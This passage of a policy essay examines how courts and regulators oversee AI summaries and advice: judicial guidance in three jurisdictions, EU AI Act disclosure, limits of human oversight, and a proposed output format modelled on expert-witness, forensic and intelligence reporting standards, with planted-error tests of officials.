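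That line protects a judge's private thinking, but a memo that adds nothing may still leave something out. The losing party would have no right to see the memo, even though it might be the only document that shows what the judge never read.

### Checking and disclosing

Guidance for judges is stricter about checking AI output than about telling the parties:

| | Must judges check AI output? | Must judges disclose their use of AI? | Must the parties disclose theirs? |
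|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Yes | They should consider it | Depends on the court |
| England and Wales | Yes | Not generally | A judge may ask |
| Ireland | Yes | No reported duty | Yes, for submissions |

The US federal judiciary's administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025. The guidance is not public, but Ho and Martin report that it cautions against delegating core judicial functions. The office's director told Senator Grassley that it also recommends verifying all AI output and suggests that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual judges and state courts add their own rules. CalMatters found that the court in Los Angeles has to disclose AI use only if AI wrote an entire document.

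Under guidance in England and Wales since 2023, judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. But if a litigant's document looks AI-written, the judge can ask what accuracy checks the litigant made, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025).

Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* reports that the same guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. This makes sense if invented cases are the main danger, but it allows judges to use AI for summaries, where its errors are hardest to see.

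Under guidelines issued in 2025, Irish judges should verify AI output independently and should never enter confidential information into a public chatbot, even a paid one. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI ‘red flags’ for judges* (2025), the guidelines do not recommend public tools for legal analysis, or for research that a judge can't verify, but accept their use for speeches and routine tasks.

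Irish litigants face stricter rules. William Fry's *Managing AI risk in Irish litigation* explains that in March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Guerin v O'Doherty* that parties must tell the court and the other side if AI helped prepare their submissions, and must verify all its output. Witnesses must also declare that generative AI did not produce the substance of their statements, according to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings*. Further directions on court documents took effect on 1 September 2026.

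Different rules should arguably apply to judges and parties, because a party's submission may mislead the court, while a judge publishes reasons that the parties can attack on appeal. But this assumes that the reasons are the judge's own. If AI wrote them, they no longer show how she reached the result, and the parties have no other evidence of it.

US federal agencies have rules of their own. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Unlike the 2024 rules it replaced, the memorandum does not list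 notifying people about an unfavourable AI-assisted decision among its minimum practices. Someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to ask for a human review of it. (The government may have changed these rules since.)

The "principal basis" test leaves a gap similar to the one in the EU's categories. Even if an official reads only a summary and has no other source of facts, her agency could argue that the summary is not the principal basis for her decision because she decides on the facts.

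The AI Act will require more disclosure than any of this guidance. Under Article 26, a body that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. Article 86 will let a person who is significantly affected ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article clearly entitles that person to see the prompt or the documents the system searched.

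### Can officials do the oversight that the law demands?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's accuracy and at choosing when to override it. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who used the tool instead of the people who bought or built it.

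A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

Oversight is a task like any other, so an institution can design it well and measure the results. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The evidence on performance is mixed. In Wisconsin, seeing the score did not detectably increase bail judges' mistakes. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of the Default Assistant's errors but did not clearly outperform it.

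So Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Oversight seems to work better when the official has her own source of information and enough time to use it. His argument is stronger when applied to AI summaries, because a summary replaces the source she would need to check it against.

An agency could measure this by planting errors in closed files and counting how many its staff catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between about 66% and 90%. An agency that had promised 95% would know it had fallen short. Agencies would need to count omissions separately, because staff who catch every misquotation may still not notice when documents are missing.

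Green would not object to such a test. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a tool, and that the public have a chance to review it. He and his critics disagree less about whether to test oversight than about what should happen when it hasn't been tested. The AI Act allows courts to use a high-risk system if its design makes oversight possible, whereas Green would first require evidence that the oversight works. His rule seems better for decisions that can take away a person's liberty or home, because otherwise a failed safeguard would be discovered only after it had harmed people.

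### What disclosure gives the losing party

Telling a party that AI was involved does little by itself. Suppose the regulator fines the care home after the AI summary omits the letter that suspended the staffing rule. What the home can learn depends on how much the regulator discloses:

| The regulator discloses | What the care home can learn |
|---|---|
| That it used AI | That an AI error is possible |
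| The tool and its task | That the officer may have read a summary instead of the file |
| The summary | That the letter is missing from it |
| The question, the documents searched and the pages retrieved | That the question was too narrow and the search stopped before page 47 |

The first level gives the home a suspicion but no ground of appeal. The third would be enough here, because the home received the letter and would notice that it was missing. The home could object even without disclosure if the decision ignored the letter, but the summary would help to prove that the officer had never considered it, which is the failure that made the decision in the uranium case invalid.

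A party who doesn't know what is missing needs the fourth level. Ho and Martin describe how an AI agent analysing public comments might search for "law professors" but not for "Sierra Club", an environmental group, and so miss an issue that only that group had raised. A person who lost because of that omission could read the whole memo without finding anything wrong. An asylum seeker may be in the same position if a search of official reports misses the one that supports his account.

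Full disclosure also has drawbacks. A judge's prompts reveal her tentative views, including the ones she abandoned. Losing parties could cite any awkwardly worded question as evidence of bias, and judges might respond by using AI secretly or not keeping records. Secrecy of deliberations was also one of Sheehan's reasons for forbidding an arbitrator to delegate. That principle should keep a judge from sharing a case with an outside company, but it can also prevent the losing party from finding out that she did.

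One compromise is for the decision-maker to disclose the tool and its task in every case, keep the full record of prompts and searches, and let a reviewing court inspect that record privately when a party gives a specific reason. The Court of Justice deals with trade secrets in a similar way. The care home could point to the letter, and the court could check whether the officer received it. The asylum seeker would benefit less, because he can't give a specific reason without knowing what the search missed. To protect him, the agency or an independent auditor would have to examine a sample of searches without waiting for a complaint.

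## How should an AI advisory output be written?

An AI advisory output should give a separate finding on each part of the legal test, link each finding to a passage the official can open, and list what the system did not search or could not judge. None of the experiments described so far tested this format as a whole. The recommendation is based partly on their results for single features and partly on older rules for expert witnesses, forensic scientists and intelligence analysts.

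### Expert witnesses

The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* requires experts in the civil courts of England and Wales to put their duty to help the court above any duty to whoever instructs or pays them. A supplementary practice direction from the ministry requires them to consider facts that might detract from their opinion, summarise the range of opinion where experts differ, and make clear when a question falls outside their expertise or they lack the information to answer it.

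Most of this also applies to AI. An expert's report must also give the expert's qualifications, and the nearest equivalent for an AI tool is its version and its error rate on similar cases. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) suggests testing independence by asking whether the expert would give the same opinion if another party gave the same instructions. This test is hard to run on a person, who remembers the first answer, but an agency can easily run it on an AI tool by submitting the same file twice, once as if for the applicant and once as if for an objector. Some tools would probably fail, since models summarised the Swiss judgments differently for different readers.

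An expert witness who signs a false statement of truth without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. A court can't punish a language model, so the same statement at the end of an AI memo would be worthless. Instead, a named official has to answer for the tool, including its version, its documents and its statement of the law.

Another problem is that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined", as Furman (2026) writes for the US committee on evidence rules in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. An official can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but each reply is a new output and may not show how the model reached the first one. The committee has redrafted a proposed Rule 707, under which a party that offers AI evidence without an expert witness would ordinarily have to provide one to explain the system. No American evidence rule now squarely stops a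 police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

Rule 707 may never take effect. At a meeting in October 2026, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November the judiciary was close to shelving its AI rules project. Even if the rule took effect, it would cover evidence that a party offers at trial, not a memo that a judge gets from her own AI tool.

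English courts already have a procedure for assessors, human advisers whom a judge may appoint to help with a technical subject and whom nobody can question. The court gives the parties at least 21 days' notice of the assessor's name and qualifications, and they have seven days to object. They also receive a copy of any report. A regulator could treat an AI tool the same way by telling the applicant which tool it plans to use and sending them the output for a response. This would be harder when a judge uses AI for private research, which courts have reasons to keep confidential.

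### Forensic reports

A forensic scientist usually can't tell whether a suspect broke a window, but she can estimate how well her findings fit each side's account. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), tells scientists to express this as a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Here *E* stands for the findings, *H*₁ for one side's account and *H*₂ for the other's. In one of ENFSI's examples, the police allege that a man kicked in a double-glazed window. If he did, the examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Reporting only the match would mislead the court, because the missing fragments are also evidence. ENFSI therefore wants examiners to write down what they expect to find before they look.

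An agency could borrow this step to catch omissions. Before giving the tool a file, the agency would list the documents that a sound application of this type should contain. Any document missing from the file would then appear as a gap in the list.

An output that states a forensic conclusion in words should print the number beside them, because the same words can mean different things on different scales. "Much more probable" means a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 on ENFSI's scale, but between 100 and 1,000 on the scale in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales. Even adding the number may not be enough. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of the research on presenting likelihood ratios, concluded that existing studies do not show which way is best.

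A likelihood ratio also needs defensible probabilities. Forensic scientists base them on data or documented experience, and the Regulator wants them to test that experience against cases with known answers. A language model will readily generate a ratio without such data or experience, so a tool should print one only if it can show the calculation.

### Intelligence analysis

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts at US intelligence agencies to put their main message first, separate source information from assumptions and judgments, acknowledge significant contrary information and, where appropriate, identify what would change their judgment. They must also use fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%.

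The directive forbids analysts from stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst could think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one informant. Research from the National Intelligence University found that assessments that mixed the two had confused senior readers.

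Analysts also have to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. This matters more for AI, because a model's answer can change between runs. The agency's software would have to keep earlier outputs and flag any change.

### A poor output

In an invented case, a plant that stores ammonia must test its 24 emergency shut-off valves every three months. The owner asks the regulator to change this condition of its licence to one test a year. The regulator may agree only if:

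1. the owner has consulted the fire service
2. the owner has kept to the existing condition for three years
3. the change would not significantly increase the risk of a leak
4. the benefit justifies any extra risk.

The regulator's AI tool produces this:

> Approve, 92% confidence. The valves passed 99.3% of tests, and annual testing is consistent with industry practice.

The official can't tell whether the 92% is the probability that the request meets the legal test, the probability that no leak will follow, or the model's rating of its own answer.

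Even if 92% is the probability that the request meets the test, "approve" does not follow from it. Suppose that wrongly relaxing the condition does *k* times as much harm as wrongly refusing. Approval then causes less expected harm only if the probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If *k* is 20, the threshold is about 95%, so a 92% probability is a reason to refuse. Somebody chose the tool's threshold, perhaps without realising it, and the official can't see it. *Promoting transparency in forensic science by integrating categorical and evaluative reporting* (Sigman and Williams, 2023) discusses the same problem in forensic reports that give a firm category without stating the strength of the evidence or the threshold behind it.

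The phrase "consistent with" is also weak. The Regulator advises experts to avoid it when they have only one side's account, because the findings may fit the other side's equally well. Likewise, testing every three months may also be consistent with industry practice.

### A better output

A better output for the same request starts with the question and the answer:

> Question: May the regulator change the interval between valve tests from three months to twelve under the rules in force on 1 October 2026?
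>
> Answer: The file does not yet support the change. The owner meets elements 1 and 2. The file does not establish element 3, because staff greased the valves before most of the tests. Element 4 is for the officer to decide.

It then gives a finding on each element, with links to the pages:

| Element | Finding | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fire service consulted | Met: "We have no objection" | Tested | Letter, p. 88 |
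| 2. Condition kept for three years | Met: 12 rounds of tests, none late | Tested | Test records, pp. 201–248 |
| 3. No significant increase in risk | Not shown: "Greased all 24 valves ahead of tomorrow's test", and similar entries before eight other rounds | Inferred | Maintenance log, p. 412 and eight linked pages |
| 4. Benefit justifies extra risk | No finding | Untested | None |

The rest fits on the same page:

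- Searched: the 640-page application and the regulator's inspection reports since 2023.
- Not searched: the valve maker's manual, which the owner cites but did not attach, and 31 handwritten pages that the software could not read.
- Strongest evidence against the answer: the valves passed 286 of 288 tests, including 70 of the 72 that staff carried out without greasing them first.
- Could not assess: the condition of the valves today, and how badly a leak would affect the neighbours.
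- What would change the finding: a record of how many valves staff found stuck when they greased them.

"Tested" means that a passage in the file directly supports the finding. "Inferred" means that the finding also depends on an assumption, and "untested" means that the tool has made no finding. The model should not label its own findings "tested". Software can instead require a quotation and locate it in the file, as the Default Assistant in Los Angeles does.

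The Default Assistant gives every requirement one of two labels. Worledge and colleagues report that the law students who prepared the correct answers could also choose "unclear", but did so only 11 times in 8,400 answers. Two labels may therefore be enough for a narrow checklist, but they would not be for element 4, where any finding by the tool would be a guess about the regulator's priorities.

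The same researchers warn that software can lock an institution into an old practice. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and if they adopt it, somebody will have to update the tool. Printing the date of the rules at the top of the output can help the reader notice when they are out of date.

### The reasoning behind element 3

The official should be able to open the calculation behind an inferred finding. A valve that breaks between tests stays broken until somebody tests it. If valves fail at a constant rate, each failure lasts for half the interval on average:

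$$\text{share of time broken} \approx \frac{\text{failures per year} \times \text{years between tests}}{2}$$

Over three years, 24 valves had two failures between them, or about 0.028 per valve per year. At that rate, each valve would be broken about 0.35% of the time with tests every three months and 1.4% with annual tests. But both failures came in the three rounds when staff had not greased the valves first. If greasing hid the failures in the other nine rounds, the true rate is four times as high, and each valve would be broken about 1.4% of the time with tests every three months and 5.6% with annual tests.

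The file isn't enough to determine whether greasing hid failures, but a likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports that explanation. If greasing made no difference, both failures would fall in those three rounds by chance about 6% of the time; if greasing hid every failure, they always would. The ratio is therefore about 16, which is moderate support on ENFSI's scale.

A ratio of 16 implies a 94% probability that greasing hid the failures only if the official had thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand. If she had given the greasing explanation a 20% chance, she should now give it 80%. The ratio also depends on the explanations being compared, and falls to about 2.6 if greasing hid only half of the failures. The official, or an engineer who advises her, has to judge which explanation is realistic.

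### Should the output recommend a result?

Under all three older standards, advisers should give their honest opinion on matters within their competence but leave the decision to others. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, but it also bars them from shaping an assessment to promote a policy. The Regulator tells forensic experts to leave guilt to the court. In the ammonia case, the tool should therefore give a judgment on element 3 but not on element 4.

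Whether this produces better decisions depends on how good the tool is. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 requests turn on an element the official can check against the file, and 400 turn on a judgment like element 4. These are invented rates:

| | Checkable elements | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Officials right without advice | 85% | 75% |
| Tool right | 95% | 65% |
| Officials follow correct advice | 97% | 90% |
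| Officials follow wrong advice | 40% | 70% |

Without recommendations, officials decide 810 requests correctly. If the tool always recommends a result, they decide 847 correctly. If it makes recommendations only on checkable elements, they decide 871 correctly, because they no longer adopt its mistakes on the elements that require judgment.

The ranking changes if the tool is more accurate. With these rates, advice on the judgments helps once the tool is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 85% of the time, always recommending gives 895 correct decisions, and withholding the advice causes 24 errors. An agency can measure the tool's accuracy when the disputed question is a prediction, such as whether a valve will fail. But a judgment like element 4 often has no agreed right answer, so those who would withhold the advice can object that nobody can measure whether the tool is right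 85% of the time.

A third option is to show the official the recommendation only after she has recorded her own view. The Regulator regards a second opinion as more valuable evidence of consistency when the reviewer has not seen the first. Disagreements between the official and the tool would show which cases deserve another look. The agency would also have a record of first judgments, which it needs to measure over-reliance. However, this option takes more time and, if the tool is accurate, leads officials to reject good advice more often.

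Recommending only on checkable elements seems the best default. For decisions that could cause serious harm, the agency could add an overall recommendation after the official has recorded a view. An immediate overall recommendation makes sense when mistakes are easy to reverse and officials have done better with it in tests on past cases. None of these choices makes the output neutral, because an official who reads that a request fails on element 3 can work out what the tool would recommend.

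### Will officials read it, and will balance mislead them?

The better output is many times longer than the poor one, and an official with about four minutes for each case, like the attorneys in Los Angeles, might read only the answer at the top. The answer therefore names the weak element and the cause of the doubt, so that she can open the entry on page 412 and skip the rest. If she has no time even for that, a better format won't help. The students who prepared the correct answers in Los Angeles took an average of 14.1 minutes per case to apply the full checklist.

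The section on contrary evidence might also make a one-sided case look close. Balance in ENFSI's sense means asking how probable the same findings would be under each account, not giving each account equal space. The findings can be far more probable under one account than the other. If the tool finds no serious contrary evidence, the output should report that the search found none, rather than that none exists, and describe the search. The Regulator draws the same distinction for laboratories, where "I found none of the material" is a fact but "none of the material was present" may not be.

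The choice of alternative also matters. ENFSI warns that using "he has nothing to do with it" as the alternative can make the evidence against a suspect look as strong as possible. A tool could similarly make the owner's request look cautious by comparing annual testing with no testing. It should compare annual testing with the existing condition, and perhaps with a compromise such as testing every six months.

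### Testing the format with planted errors

An institution can also compare formats by planting errors in closed cases. It should test staff without their knowledge where possible. The Regulator recommends blind tests for forensic experts but accepts that they are difficult to run.

Suppose a regulator plants 40 errors, one per file, and officials accept 24 of them. The rate is 60%. With *n* errors and an observed rate *r*, an approximate 95% interval is

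$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 0.15$$

The true rate is therefore probably between about 45% and 75%. To measure it to within five percentage points, the regulator would need about 370 errors. The range assumes that the 40 results are independent. If five officials reviewed eight files each, one careless official could account for much of the total, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

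Suppose other officials see the same errors in the new format and accept 14 of 40, or 35%. That is 25 percentage points lower, with an interval from about 4 to 46. This would be good evidence that the new format helps, but the size of the benefit would still be very uncertain.

The regulator should report separate miss rates for misquotations and missing documents. If 20 of the 40 errors were misquotations and 20 were missing documents, an overall miss rate of 60% could mean that officials overlooked four misquotations and every missing document. The regulator should also use errors the tool has actually made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

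The test also needs files without planted errors, because officials who suspect they are being tested could catch every error by rejecting every output, and this would show only in the files where the output is correct. Another group should decide the same cases without AI. If that group gets 30% of the cases with planted errors wrong, the AI output accounts for only about half of the 60%.

If officials accept 60% of the tool's serious errors, and the tool makes a serious error in 5% of its outputs, they will accept a serious error in about 3% of real cases, or 300 out of 10,000. The regulator can then compare the harm from those 300 errors with the cost of giving its staff more time, or of having a second person read the file without seeing the output.
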